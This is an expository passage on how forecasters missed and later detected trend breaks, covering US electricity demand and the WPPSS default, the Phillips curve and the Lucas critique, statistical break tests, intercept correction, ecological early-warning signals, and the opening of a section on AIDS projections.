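Electricity sales barely changed in 1974, but the country had just been through an oil embargo and was in a recession. Some forecasters expected 7% growth to resume from a lower base, which would have made 1974 a level shift. Others thought the long-run rate might drop as far as 5%. Sales then grew by about 6% in 1976 and 5% in 1977, which looked like a return to near-normal growth.

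The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, has collected the utilities' own ten-year forecasts since 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) is named for the fan shape these forecasts make on one graph, because each year's line starts near the actual figure and rises less steeply than the last. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives the forecast growth rates from 1977 on. The right-hand column below is calculated from federal figures for electricity sales. Sales differ slightly from demand on the utilities' systems, so the comparison is accurate only to a few tenths of a percentage point.

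| Forecast made in | Forecast growth over ten years (% a year) | Actual growth in sales (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 1979 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 1981 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 1983 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 1985 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1987 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 1989 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 1992 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Actual growth in electricity demand hardly changed. The utilities took about six years to lower their forecasts to the actual rate, and their forecasts were then slightly too low for the next decade. A planner using the 1977 forecast would have overestimated demand in 1987 by 38%.

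Much of the early error arose because most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand with simple trend lines that left out both the economy and the price of electricity. In 1971 the company building the Midland nuclear plant in Michigan forecast that peak demand would grow by 7.6% a year to 1980, and federal licensing staff judged this reasonable. According to a later assessment in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the forecasts were clearly too high even for 1971 to 1975. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, attributes the errors to an unexpected economic slowdown and to either the unexpected permanence of higher prices or a failure to see how strongly customers would react to them.

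Later forecasts were too low for other reasons. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, observes that after the 1970s many utilities had a reason to forecast low, because a high forecast could lead regulators to press them into building plants they might not need. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* also found NERC's forecasts since 1983 too low. A reader objected in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* that forecasts assume average weather while recorded peaks depend on the actual weather. A hot summer could explain a shortfall in a single year, but not one that lasts ten years.

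### What the overbuilding cost

A large plant took most of a decade to build, so utilities kept finishing plants they had ordered based on the old forecasts. Capacity grew almost 50% between 1973 and 1982. The reserve margin, the percentage by which available capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21% to a high of about 37% before easing to 33%. Hemphill (1984), measuring it differently, put the 1982 figure at a record 39%. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, the margin peaked as companies completed plants they had begun before they accepted slow growth as normal. In 1984 some forecasters still regarded the late 1970s as an anomaly.

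Utilities cancelled over 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983. They had almost $10 billion (in 1982 dollars) tied up in the 26 cancelled sites where they had spent the most. Nearly 80% of utilities had one of the top two credit ratings at the start of the 1970s, but fewer than a quarter did by the early 1980s.

The worst case was in the Pacific Northwest, where the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS, soon known as "Whoops"), a consortium of public utilities, set out to build five nuclear plants while regional demand was growing 7% a year (*Washington's $2.25 billion nuclear power plant fiasco*, The Christian Science Monitor). In June 1976 the head of the federal agency that sells the region's hydroelectric power warned utilities that by mid-1983 it might not be able to meet their needs (Financial History, 2022).

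The forecast behind the last two plants came from the utilities' trade group. According to Financial History, the group did no economic modelling and added up the forecasts of more than 115 customers. If every customer extends the same old trend, adding up their forecasts cancels none of the error. In 1974 the group expected the region to need an average of 19,199 megawatts in 1981–82. In 1977 it cut this to 17,789, a reduction larger than the output of a 1,100-megawatt plant. The group's ten-year forecast that February, the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee's *West Group Forecast* (1977), already put growth in peak demand at only 4.6% a year, but construction continued for almost five more years.

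WPPSS cancelled plants 4 and 5 in 1982. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had never had the authority to promise to pay for them, and that summer WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. It was by far the largest municipal default in American history, according to Time's *Whoops! A $2 Billion Blunder*. Bondholders eventually got back about ten cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. The agency had predicted a shortage for mid-1983. Cost overruns and the court ruling also helped cause the default, but if demand had been growing at 7%, the region could have used the plants.

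### Who objected, and on what grounds

The earliest good objection to the official projections of electricity demand came in November 1972, before the oil embargo. Duane Chapman, Timothy Tyrrell and Timothy Mount argued in *Science* that demand depends on price as well as on population and income, and that if prices stopped falling, demand would grow much more slowly than projected.

Amory Lovins, a physicist working for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, made the case famous in *Foreign Affairs* four years later. He complained that federal forecasts as recent as 1972 had "wholly ignored" both conservation and the effect of price. He also argued that delivering the energy equivalent of a barrel of oil a day through a new nuclear plant took $200,000 to $300,000 of investment, while saving the same amount usually took less than $8,000. The government's ten-year energy programme would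 absorb about three-quarters of the country's net private investment, which seemed politically impossible. Assuming electricity growth of 5.5% a year instead of 6.5% reduced the bill by about 18%.

Most official projections had the United States using 130 to 170 quadrillion BTU of energy in 2000, up from 75. Lovins sketched a path to about 95, remarkably close to the actual figure of about 99. His critics had been scathing. *Soft vs hard energy paths* collects ten hostile or sceptical essays, one subtitled "A Path Too Soft to Travel". Lovins was right about the total but not about electricity. He thought an affluent economy could do without central power stations altogether, whereas Americans bought over 80% more electricity in 2000 than in 1976, nearly all of it from central stations. His argument was also partly a recommendation, so it isn't obvious how much credit he deserves for predicting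 what people would do anyway.

### Flat for fifteen years, then rising again

American electricity consumption continued to grow by 2% to 3% a year through the 1990s, then stopped growing in the mid-2000s. It has fallen in twelve years since 1950, nine of them after 2007 (EIA, *Use of electricity*). More efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing to services offset the effects of population and economic growth (EIA, *After more than a decade of little change*, 2025). A new refrigerator, for example, is bigger than one from the late 1970s but uses less than a third as much electricity (EIA).

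The 2008–09 recession made this second break hard to recognise, as the embargo had with the first. In 2012 EIA expected growth to "rebound somewhat", with consumption rising 22% between 2010 and 2035. Assuming even growth over that period, the forecast was about 9% too high by 2020. Planners eventually lowered their forecasts. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that in the mid-2010s NERC's ten-year forecasts of peak growth reached record lows of 0.99% for summer and 0.92% for winter, and that NERC expected them to keep declining. New England's grid operator forecast that electricity use would fall 0.6% a year (Utility Dive).

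Consumption then rose by an average of 2.1% a year over the five years to 2025, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The 2025 total of 4.20 trillion kilowatt-hours is the highest on record and 14 times the 1950 figure. Data centres are an important cause of the growth but still account for a small part of total consumption. The EIA estimates that servers used about 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025 (OK Energy Today, *Data center electricity use on the rise*, 2026). This is roughly 2.5% of the country's consumption, excluding cooling.

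Forecasts later rose even faster than they had fallen. Grid Strategies, a consultancy that adds up planners' filings, found that in 2022 planners expected peak demand to grow by 23 gigawatts over five years, and in 2024 they expected it to grow by 128 gigawatts. Some of that is probably double counting, since a developer may ask several utilities to connect the same data centre. The Northwest's total in 1974 had the opposite flaw, because everyone left something out.

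EIA's short-term forecasts of growth in US electricity use have also changed repeatedly. For 2026, it forecast 2.6% in November 2025, counting only sales (EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025)), and 1% in January (EIA (2026)). The forecast was 1.8% by July, based on the totals in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026), and 2.2% by October, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). For 2027, EIA forecast 3% in January and July but only 1.6% by October. During 2026, Texas paused the connection of new data-centre projects to its grid. In November 2026, EIA forecast that generation would grow just 1.2% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026).

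The American Public Power Association's summary of EIA's 2026 outlook gives growth in electricity consumption of 0.9% to 1.6% a year to 2050, while EIA's own explanatory page gives about 2% for one of the outlook's cases. Growth of 0.9% a year would raise consumption 25% by 2050, and growth of 2% would raise it 64%. Five years of growth at 2% have ended the flat period, but they are too few to establish a new long-run rate.

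### A curve that lasted almost a century

While utilities were laying rulers along electricity demand, economists had found a regularity of their own. In 1958 A. W. Phillips of the London School of Economics (not the Peter Phillips of *The Mysteries of Trend*) compared unemployment in Britain with the growth of wages from 1861 to 1957. When unemployment was low, wages rose quickly. Phillips fitted a curve to the years before the First World War:

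wage growth = 9.638 × *u*^(−1.394) − 0.9

Here *u* is the unemployment rate and both rates are in per cent. On the curve, wages are constant at about 5.5% unemployment and rise by about 2% a year at 2.5% unemployment. Since output per worker also grew by about 2% a year, 2.5% unemployment seemed compatible with stable prices. The curve was fitted to data that ended in 1913, but the observations from 1948 to 1957 fell close to it, a better out-of-sample record than Pearl and Reed's.

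In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States, with price inflation in place of wages, and described it as a menu of choices between inflation and unemployment. Stable prices would mean 5% to 6% unemployment, and 3% unemployment would mean inflation of 4% to 5% a year. They warned that the curve might shift as policy changed, but many readers ignored the warning.

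For most of the 1960s the menu worked.

| Year | US unemployment (%) | US consumer price inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 |
| 1983 | 9.6 | 3.2 |

By 1971 unemployment had risen most of the way back to its 1961 level, but inflation was four times as high as in 1961. By 1975 both were higher than at any point in the 1960s.

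### The prediction of Phelps and Friedman

Edmund Phelps, in a 1967 article, and Milton Friedman, in a December 1967 lecture published in 1968, had predicted this. They argued that workers and employers care about what wages will buy. If both expect prices to rise 5%, they will add 5% to the wage increase they would otherwise have agreed on. Inflation lowers unemployment only while it is higher than people expect, and people will not keep being surprised by the same rate of inflation. Keeping unemployment below a certain level, which Friedman called the natural rate, therefore requires inflation to keep rising.

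Suppose inflation equals expected inflation plus 0.5 × (6 − unemployment), so the natural rate of unemployment is 6%. Suppose also that prices have been stable for years and everybody expects zero inflation. An economist studying this period will find a neat curve, on which 6% unemployment goes with zero inflation and 4% goes with 1%. One per cent inflation seems acceptable in return for lower unemployment, so the government holds unemployment at 4%.

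In the first year, inflation is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1%, matching the curve. If people then expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, it rises to 1 + 1 = 2% in the second year and 3% in the third. After ten years inflation is 10%, while the old curve still gives 1%. Going back to 6% unemployment only stops inflation from rising further. To return it to zero, the government would have to accept 8% unemployment for ten years, or 11% for four.

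In the terms of Castle and colleagues, expected inflation was the break driver. It had been nearly constant for decades, so its effect was not visible in the data, and a model that left it out fitted very well. Expected inflation began to change because policymakers tried to exploit the Phillips curve.

The oil shocks of 1973–74 and 1979 would have raised inflation and unemployment together even if Phelps and Friedman had been wrong. The years 1970 and 1971 are a better test because they came before the oil embargo. Unemployment rose by more than two percentage points in that period, while inflation stayed above 4%. The prediction therefore holds up, though it doesn't account for all of the 13.5% inflation in 1980.

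### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas turned the episode into a general argument against using estimated relationships to choose policy. It runs as follows:

1. An economist estimates from past data how some outcome responds to policy, for example *y* = *a* + *bx*, where *x* is the policy.
2. To advise on a new policy, the economist puts the new *x* into the equation and keeps the old *a* and *b*.
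3. But *a* and *b* summarise the decisions of many people, who decide partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do.
4. If the government starts to behave differently and people notice, they will expect different things and make different decisions.
5. So *a* and *b* change along with the policy, and the equation may fail just when someone relies on it to choose one.

An equation that fits past data well may still fail under a new policy, because all those data come from the old one. Lucas accepted that such equations can forecast well as long as the policy stays the same.

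Thomas Sargent had given an example of this in 1971, drawn from tests of Friedman's claim. Around 1970 several economists had estimated how much of last year's inflation passed into this year's, and got figures well below one. With a figure of 0.5 in the worked example, inflation at 4% unemployment settles at 2% instead of rising without limit, so governments still seemed able to keep unemployment low by accepting steady, higher inflation. Sargent pointed out that under the old policies inflation had usually faded after a year or two, so sensible people expected only part of it to last. The estimates reflected that expectation and gave no information about what people would expect once the government let inflation persist. As the data of the 1970s came in, the estimates climbed towards one.

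### Does the critique matter in practice?

The logic of the critique is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how far *a* and *b* will move. One way to test this is to estimate a relationship, show that policy changed during the period, and use formal tests for breaks to check whether the relationship changed at the same time. If the relationship held steady, expectations of policy presumably didn't matter much in that case.

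Many relationships passed tests of whether they broke when policy changed. Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed such tests in 1992 and found that the Lucas critique had little force in the cases they examined. Three years later, Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the hundreds of papers that cited Lucas and found very few with real evidence that the critique applied. In 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported that some models built on forward-looking expectations, which were supposed to be immune to the critique, were less stable than older, backward-looking models.

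These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests can miss the effect they are meant to detect. In 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which the critique held, ran the tests on samples of realistic length, and found that they often failed to detect it. Glenn Rudebusch concluded in 2005 that the changes in American monetary policy since the 1960s should have shifted the usual equations only slightly, by too little to detect amid the noise. An old equation may therefore be a tolerable guide after an ordinary change of policy, but it can be badly wrong after a drastic one. Sargent studied four European hyperinflations of the 1920s that ended almost at once after governments reformed their budgets and currencies, without the years of mass unemployment that the worked example implies.

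Even the equation that includes last year's inflation depends on a policy regime. After the 1980s, central banks kept inflation low for so long that people came to expect about 2%, whatever inflation had been the year before. In June 2022, with American inflation at 9.1%, the economist Lawrence Summers estimated that containing it would take roughly two years of 7.5% unemployment or one year of 10%. A year later inflation was 3%, and unemployment had stayed below 4%. Recovering supply chains and cheaper energy caused part of the fall, so this isn't a clean test either, but arithmetic based on the 1970s gave a very poor forecast.

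### Why theory caught one break and not the other

Castle and colleagues knew of no clear-cut forecast of an economic break, but Phelps and Friedman came close. They gave the cause and direction of the break while the Phillips curve still fitted the data. They couldn't give a date because their forecast depended on what governments would do. Friedman made only a rough guess at the timing, with two to five years for the initial effects and perhaps a couple of decades for full adjustment.

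The economists also had an easier problem than the electricity planners. They only had to recognize that people learn to expect inflation to predict the failure of the Phillips curve. A planner could predict the break in electricity demand only by knowing that engineers had run out of improvements, that fuel and construction costs would soar, and that customers would use less electricity as prices rose. Engineers could see by the late 1960s that they had run out of improvements, and introductory textbooks explain how customers respond to higher prices. But hardly anyone could have predicted the oil embargo of October 1973, which drove up fuel costs.

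Planners could also have made a conditional forecast, with one growth rate if electricity prices kept falling and a lower one if they rose. Chapman, Tyrrell and Mount offered them roughly this in 1972. Such a forecast would not have dated the change, but it would have given planners a price to watch. The real price of electricity had stopped falling around 1970, about three years before demand departed from its earlier trend.

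## Finding breaks in data: statistical tests and their limits, 1960 to today

In 1977 an American electricity planner could see that sales had stalled in 1974 and were growing briskly again by 1976. The stall could have been a break in the old 7% growth trend or a temporary slump. Economists had been developing tests to distinguish the two since 1960. In most of these tests, the analyst fits one line to the whole record and separate lines to the data before and after a possible break, then checks whether the separate lines fit better by more than chance would explain.

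### Testing at a known date

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out how to test whether new observations belong to the same regression (a line fitted by least squares) as the old ones. Let *S* be the sum of squared misses around a single line, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ the sums around separate lines for the two periods. With *n* observations and *p* coefficients in each line, the test statistic is

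*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/*p*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n* − 2*p*)]

Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The top of the fraction measures the improvement per extra coefficient, and the bottom measures the noise that remains.

Suppose growth averages 7% for ten years and 2% for the next ten, with a standard deviation of five percentage points around each average. The "line" here is an average, so *p* is 1. The squared misses add up to 575 with a single average and 450 with two, so *F* is 125/25, or 5.0. If there were no break, *F* would exceed 4.4 about one time in twenty, so the break is significant at the usual 5% level.

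Students in the 1960s found Chow's paper hard to follow. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*, Chow's tests came into wide use after Franklin Fisher showed in 1970 that they were ordinary *F* tests, and they became part of all standard software.

### Searching for the date

The test assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. People often choose it because the graph seems to bend there, which makes a significant result much too easy to get. As a remedy, Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to compute the statistic for every possible date and use the largest. But the largest of many statistics tends to be high even when nothing has changed, and nobody had a general table of how high until Donald Andrews worked one out in 1993.

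*Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle* (Stock, 2004) gives two thresholds for the *t*-statistic, which is the square root of *F* when testing for a change in one coefficient. It has to exceed 1.96 if the analyst knew the date in advance, and 2.95 if they searched the middle 70% of the record. In the example it is 2.24, so the break in these twenty years of data is significant only if the analyst had the date in mind beforehand. With the same averages and noise, an analyst who searched for the date would need about 18 years of data on each side of the break for it to be significant.

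The search for a break usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, because a line fitted to only a few points is too unreliable. In a 60-year record, that excludes any break in the last nine years, the years that matter most to a forecaster. In 2003, Andrews published a separate test for breaks at the end of a sample.

Looking for one break can also miss two that offset each other, such as a fall in growth from 7% to 2% and a later return to 7%. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron dealt with several breaks in 1998. For a given number of breaks, their method chooses the dates that minimise the total squared misses across all the segments:

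minimise Σ (over segments *j*) Σ (over years *t* in segment *j*) (*y*ₜ − fitted line *j*)²

The analyst then adds another break only if the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. Without that rule the procedure would keep cutting until every few points had their own line. (Epoch AI, a research organisation, has made a simpler comparison of straight and bent lines for AI progress.)

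### Monitoring as the data arrive

A forecaster who checks a trend every year needs a running test. The usual one is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory quality control and which Brown, Durbin and Evans adapted to regressions in 1975. It adds up forecast errors. Errors on both sides of zero mostly cancel, while a run on one side accumulates. Page's version for detecting a fall is

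*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + (expected − actual)/σ − ½)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Subtracting a half each time lets the total drain away in ordinary years, and the alarm goes off when *C* passes a chosen threshold.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a change. If growth falls from 7% to 2% and the noise has a standard deviation of five points, the shift is one standard deviation. Standard tables for monitoring in both directions show that a threshold of 4 detects such a shift after about eight years on average, with a false alarm about every 168 years. A threshold of 5 takes about ten years, with a false alarm about every 465 years. Someone who knew when the change began would need only four years to detect it.

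### How an ignored break imitates a random walk

Missing a break can also lead an analyst to the wrong kind of model. Write *d*ₜ for a series' distance from its trend line, and suppose

*d*ₜ = ρ*d*ₜ₋₁ + noise

If ρ is below 1, shocks fade and the series returns to its trend, but if ρ equals 1, the series is a random walk and shocks never fade. With yearly noise of 3%, uncertainty around a stable trend stays near 3% if shocks fade at once, while a random walk's uncertainty grows to 15% after 25 years.

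In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long US economic series and could not rule out a random walk in 13 of them. Perron showed in 1989 that ignoring a single break could produce this result. If a series grows 7% a year for twenty years and 2% a year for the next twenty, and a single straight line is fitted to its logarithm, the series lies below the line for about ten years, above it for twenty and below it again for the last ten, by as much as a quarter. Those gaps change little from one year to the next, so the estimate of ρ, the fraction of a gap that carries over to the following year, is near 1 even if every shock faded within months.

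When Perron allowed for one break in 1929, the tests rejected the random walk for 11 of the 14 series, which all ended in 1970. Allowing for a break in 1973 did the same for a separate series of quarterly postwar US output. On this reading, American output mostly fluctuated around a stable trend that the Great Crash and the oil shock had each changed once. But Perron had picked those dates knowing the history. In 1992 Eric Zivot and Andrews estimated the break dates from the data, applied the stricter thresholds this requires, and found weaker evidence against the random walk for many of the series. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) lists tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends as one of the field's three main advances of the previous fifteen years.

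### Detection delay

In the best case, the forecaster knows the old trend exactly, and the noise is independent from year to year with a standard deviation of about 3%. A figure more than 6% below the trend is then outside the two-standard-deviation band. The table gives the first year in which the shortfall, without noise, exceeds 6%.

| Growth falls from 7% to | First year outside the band | Shortfall by then |
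|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2nd | 9.1% |
| 4% | 3rd | 8.2% |
| 5% | 4th | 7.3% |
| 6% | 7th | 6.4% |

Noise can make the crossing come earlier or later. It also causes false alarms, because over twenty years without a break there is about a 60% chance that at least one figure falls outside the band. A forecaster who knew when the break began could combine all the years since and detect the fall to 6% in the fifth year instead of the seventh. In practice, all these delays are longer because the old trend is also an estimate. If the forecaster misses the fall to 6% and keeps assuming 7% growth, the forecast will be 21% too high after twenty years.

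American productivity in the 1990s shows how long it takes to detect a break in real data. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) reviews what economists wrote at the time. Growth in output per hour picked up around 1995. One economist with data to the third quarter of 1998 thought it "still too early to tell" whether 25 years of slow growth had ended. Professional forecasters barely changed their long-run estimates until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000. Hansen, with data to April 2001, found a significant break, dated to 1994 in some series and 1997 in others. The faster growth faded in the mid-2000s, so it was about half over before economists agreed that it was happening.

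Data revisions make recent breaks even harder to identify. Van Norden describes a model by James Kahn and Robert Rich that estimates the probability that productivity is in a slow-growth state. In September 2006, the estimate for the first quarter of 2006 was well under 10%. By December 2008, the estimate for that same quarter was well over 95%, and 15 months later it was under 60%. Kahn and Rich had calculated that their model would have detected the 1990s acceleration within about six quarters, but estimates that are revised this much are hard to act on.

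### How common breaks are, and how many matter

The best-known count comes from James Stock and Mark Watson, who tested 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993 in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994). Quandt's statistic rejected stability at the 5% level for half of the series, including every interest-rate and inflation series. A test designed for gradual drift rejected it for 20%, and CUSUM tests rarely did. Stock and Watson also tested all 5,700 ways of using one series to help forecast another, and one test rejected stability at the looser 10% level in over 70% of the pairs. The version published in 1996 also reports substantial instability in a significant fraction of the models.

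Forecasting methods designed to cope with that instability mostly did no better. In 57% of the pairs, the most accurate of sixteen methods either kept its coefficients fixed or re-estimated them on all past data. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients came first in only 10%.

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, explain much of this. Once a forecaster finds a break, the obvious step is to throw away the older data. That removes a bias but leaves fewer observations, so the estimates get noisier. For an average growth rate with *T* years of data, a break of size δ at a known date, and a share τ of the data before it, ignoring the break gives the better forecast if

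δ² < σ²/[*T*τ(1 − τ)]

With twenty years of data, noise of five percentage points and a break halfway through, the threshold is 2.2 points. If the forecaster also has to estimate the date of the break, the threshold rises to roughly four points, even if they combine the old and new data sensibly.

Boot and Pick built a test around that threshold and applied it to 130 monthly US series in ten-year windows, with forecasts from 1970 to 2015. Andrews's test indicated a break in 22% of the windows, and Boot and Pick's indicated one worth modelling in 10%. With a richer forecasting model, the figures were 11% and 4%. Some labour-market series had breaks worth modelling in up to 70% of windows, while prices and share indices had hardly any. The gap between the tests was wide in the late 1980s but disappeared around the financial crisis of 2008–09, when the breaks were large.

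These results concern forecasts one month ahead. Ignoring a small break may still be the best available option for a long forecast, but the forecast could be far off, as with the fall from 7% to 6%.

### Why some breaks ruin forecasts

David Hendry and Michael Clements have spent three decades on the question of which changes do the damage. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, divide forecast error into seven sources and ask which of them push forecasts persistently to one side. Their main culprit is the location shift. A simple model shows why:

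*y*ₜ = θ + β(*z*ₜ₋₁ − κ) + noise

Here θ is the average of the series being forecast, *z* is a variable that helps predict it, and κ is the average of *z*. If θ moves to θ*, forecasts are wrong by θ* − θ on average until somebody changes θ in the model. If β changes, forecasts are too high when *z* is on one side of κ and too low when it is on the other, so the errors get bigger but tend to cancel.

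Leaving out a relevant variable has a similarly mild effect as long as its average doesn't change. When the process is stable, a bad model's forecasts are about as inaccurate as its fit to past data. But *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that even a model that matches the true past process will make systematic errors after a location shift. Many standard economic models make these errors worse because they are built on the assumption that a series will return to its old equilibrium, so they keep predicting a recovery. The utilities' successive forecasts from the 1970s show the same pattern.

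### Getting forecasts back on track

The oldest remedy is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If a model forecast 7% growth and actual growth was 2%, the error is −5 points. If the model then forecasts 7% again, the corrected forecast is 7 − 5 = 2%. The forecaster doesn't need to know what caused the error.

Adding the latest error to the next forecast also adds the noise in that error. If nothing has changed, the variance of the error doubles, so a typical miss of 5 points becomes 7.1. If the average has shifted by δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the uncorrected forecast has a mean squared error of σ² + δ² and the corrected one 2σ². Correction therefore improves the forecast only when the shift is larger than σ. For the fall from 7% to 2% with noise of 5 points, the two are equal. Averaging the last four errors gives a typical miss of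 5.6 points once all four come from after the break, but for the first few years it corrects for only part of the shift.

Differencing has much the same effect. The forecaster starts from the latest value instead of a fixed average and predicts only the change, so the old θ drops out of the equation. Castle and colleagues show that a common form of differencing is algebraically the same as intercept correction for forecasts one step ahead.

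They compared the methods on British data around the 2008 recession. GDP growth had a large location shift, but unemployment did not, even though output fell by about 6%. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) of forecasts one period ahead.

| Series and model | As fitted | Corrected or differenced |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2008–11, from its own past | 1.65 | 0.98 |
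| Annual GDP growth, 2008–11, also using inflation and interest rates | 2.04 | 1.14 |
| Unemployment, 2009–14, jointly with interest rates less growth | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment, 2009–14, with a return to equilibrium | 1.08 | 1.37 |

Correction cut the errors by over 40% where there was a shift but raised them by over 20% where there wasn't. The GDP comparison also used figures published in July 2011, which forecasters in 2008 did not have.

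Intercept correction suits a level shift. After a slope change, the new trend keeps moving away from the old one, and adding back the last error is never quite enough. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, propose a procedure for this case:

1. After one unusually large error, treat it as a one-off and leave the model alone.
2. If the next error is also large, on the same side and bigger, test whether a new trend starting at the break accounts for both errors better than a one-time step does.
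3. Forecast along the new trend until another large error arrives.

In 10,000 simulated series with 80 observations before the break, a slope change four times the size of the noise showed up more than 90% of the time after one new observation. A change twice the size of the noise took two observations to reach that rate. Castle and colleagues report a similar delay, two or three periods, for British money demand after the 1984 change in the law. These breaks are large compared with a fall in growth from 7% to 6% with noise of 3%, which is a break only a third the size of the noise. The smallest break in their forecast comparisons was three times as large as that. If there is no break, fitting a new trend makes forecasts somewhat worse, especially when the trend rests on a single observation.

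They also tried the procedure on British inflation, which began rising in mid-2021 and was over 9% in late 2022. After finding three breaks in the price level by spring 2022, they forecast the next sixteen months, including the peak and the start of the decline, with a typical error of about half a per cent. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), the same three economists attribute the Bank's forecast errors partly to unpredictable shocks and partly to slow reactions.

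The result is striking, but they produced it after the event, when everyone knew that the price rises had been neither blips nor a permanent acceleration. They also concede that the predicted fall in annual inflation was partly arithmetic, because the previous year's high figures were dropping out of the comparison. The procedure also needed a fourth break in October 2023. It helps forecasters recover quickly from a break but does not predict the next one.

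### Warning signs before a break

In a separate line of research, mainly from ecology, scientists look for warning signs in the data before a trend breaks. The standard statement of the theory is a 2009 review in *Nature* by Marten Scheffer and colleagues. It covers systems that keep themselves near an equilibrium, such as a lake whose plants keep the water clear. As conditions worsen, the forces that restore the equilibrium weaken, and the lake takes longer to recover from each small disturbance, which Scheffer and colleagues call critical slowing down. At the tipping point recovery stops, and the lake can turn murky permanently.

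The signal follows from the equation for ρ above. Since ρ is the share of a disturbance that survives to the next period, it rises towards 1 as recovery slows. Successive observations then resemble each other more, which is called higher autocorrelation. The variance also rises, because it equals σ²/(1 − ρ²). As ρ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the standard deviation of the fluctuations about doubles, even though the shocks are no larger.

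Some experiments have supported this. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake in Michigan to overturn its food web, using an undisturbed lake nearby for comparison. They reported in 2011 that the signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues found that fluctuations in laboratory yeast populations grew larger and slower as they approached collapse. Both teams knew that a tipping point existed and pushed the system towards it slowly.

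Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings replied in 2012 that the historical evidence was much weaker than the experimental evidence. Researchers usually take a known collapse and look for signals in the data before it. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in unchanging conditions, where no tipping point was approaching, and picked out the runs that collapsed by chance. Those runs often contained the supposed warning signs, because a population that declines steadily to extinction looks like one that is recovering more slowly. They called this the prosecutor's fallacy, because it confuses the chance of seeing a signal given a collapse with the chance of a collapse given the signal.

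They and Noam Ross argued the following year that many abrupt shifts have no critical slowing down before them. A large shock can knock a healthy system out of equilibrium, or conditions can change faster than the system can respond. The oil embargo of October 1973 was a shock of this kind, and no statistic computed from electricity sales would have predicted it. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported in 2016 that even before major financial crashes, which involve feedback loops, share prices became more variable but not more autocorrelated. Higher variability can be a useful sign of risk, but it doesn't show that a tipping point is near.

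Most long-run trends also have too few data points. Ecologists can sample a lake every few minutes, but populations and economies are often measured only once a year. With twenty annual figures and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

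## Epidemic forecasts from AIDS to overdose deaths, 1990 to 2026

Epidemiologists usually have more data than economists, often weekly counts, and they know roughly why epidemics end. As more people die or become immune, fewer are left to infect. Forecasters therefore know that growth in cases will slow, but it is hard to predict when, and how many people will have fallen ill by then.

### Farr's law and AIDS

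William Farr, who compiled the death statistics for England and Wales, reported in 1840 that deaths in a smallpox epidemic had risen and fallen along a roughly bell-shaped curve. He applied the idea in 1866, when a plague was killing Britain's cattle and a member of Parliament had warned of ruin. Farr wrote to a newspaper that the plague would soon peak. It did, and then declined faster than he had calculated, although Parliament had also just ordered the slaughter of infected animals. The pattern became known as Farr's law.

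In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California applied Farr's law to AIDS in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Langmuir had been CDC's chief epidemiologist for two decades. From yearly US case counts, which rose from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987, they projected about 200,000 cases in all, according to The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990).

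Their method works with the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's. On a bell curve (the statistician's normal curve), this ratio shrinks by the same factor every year. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, gives the factor they used as 0.8647. The projection then goes as follows:

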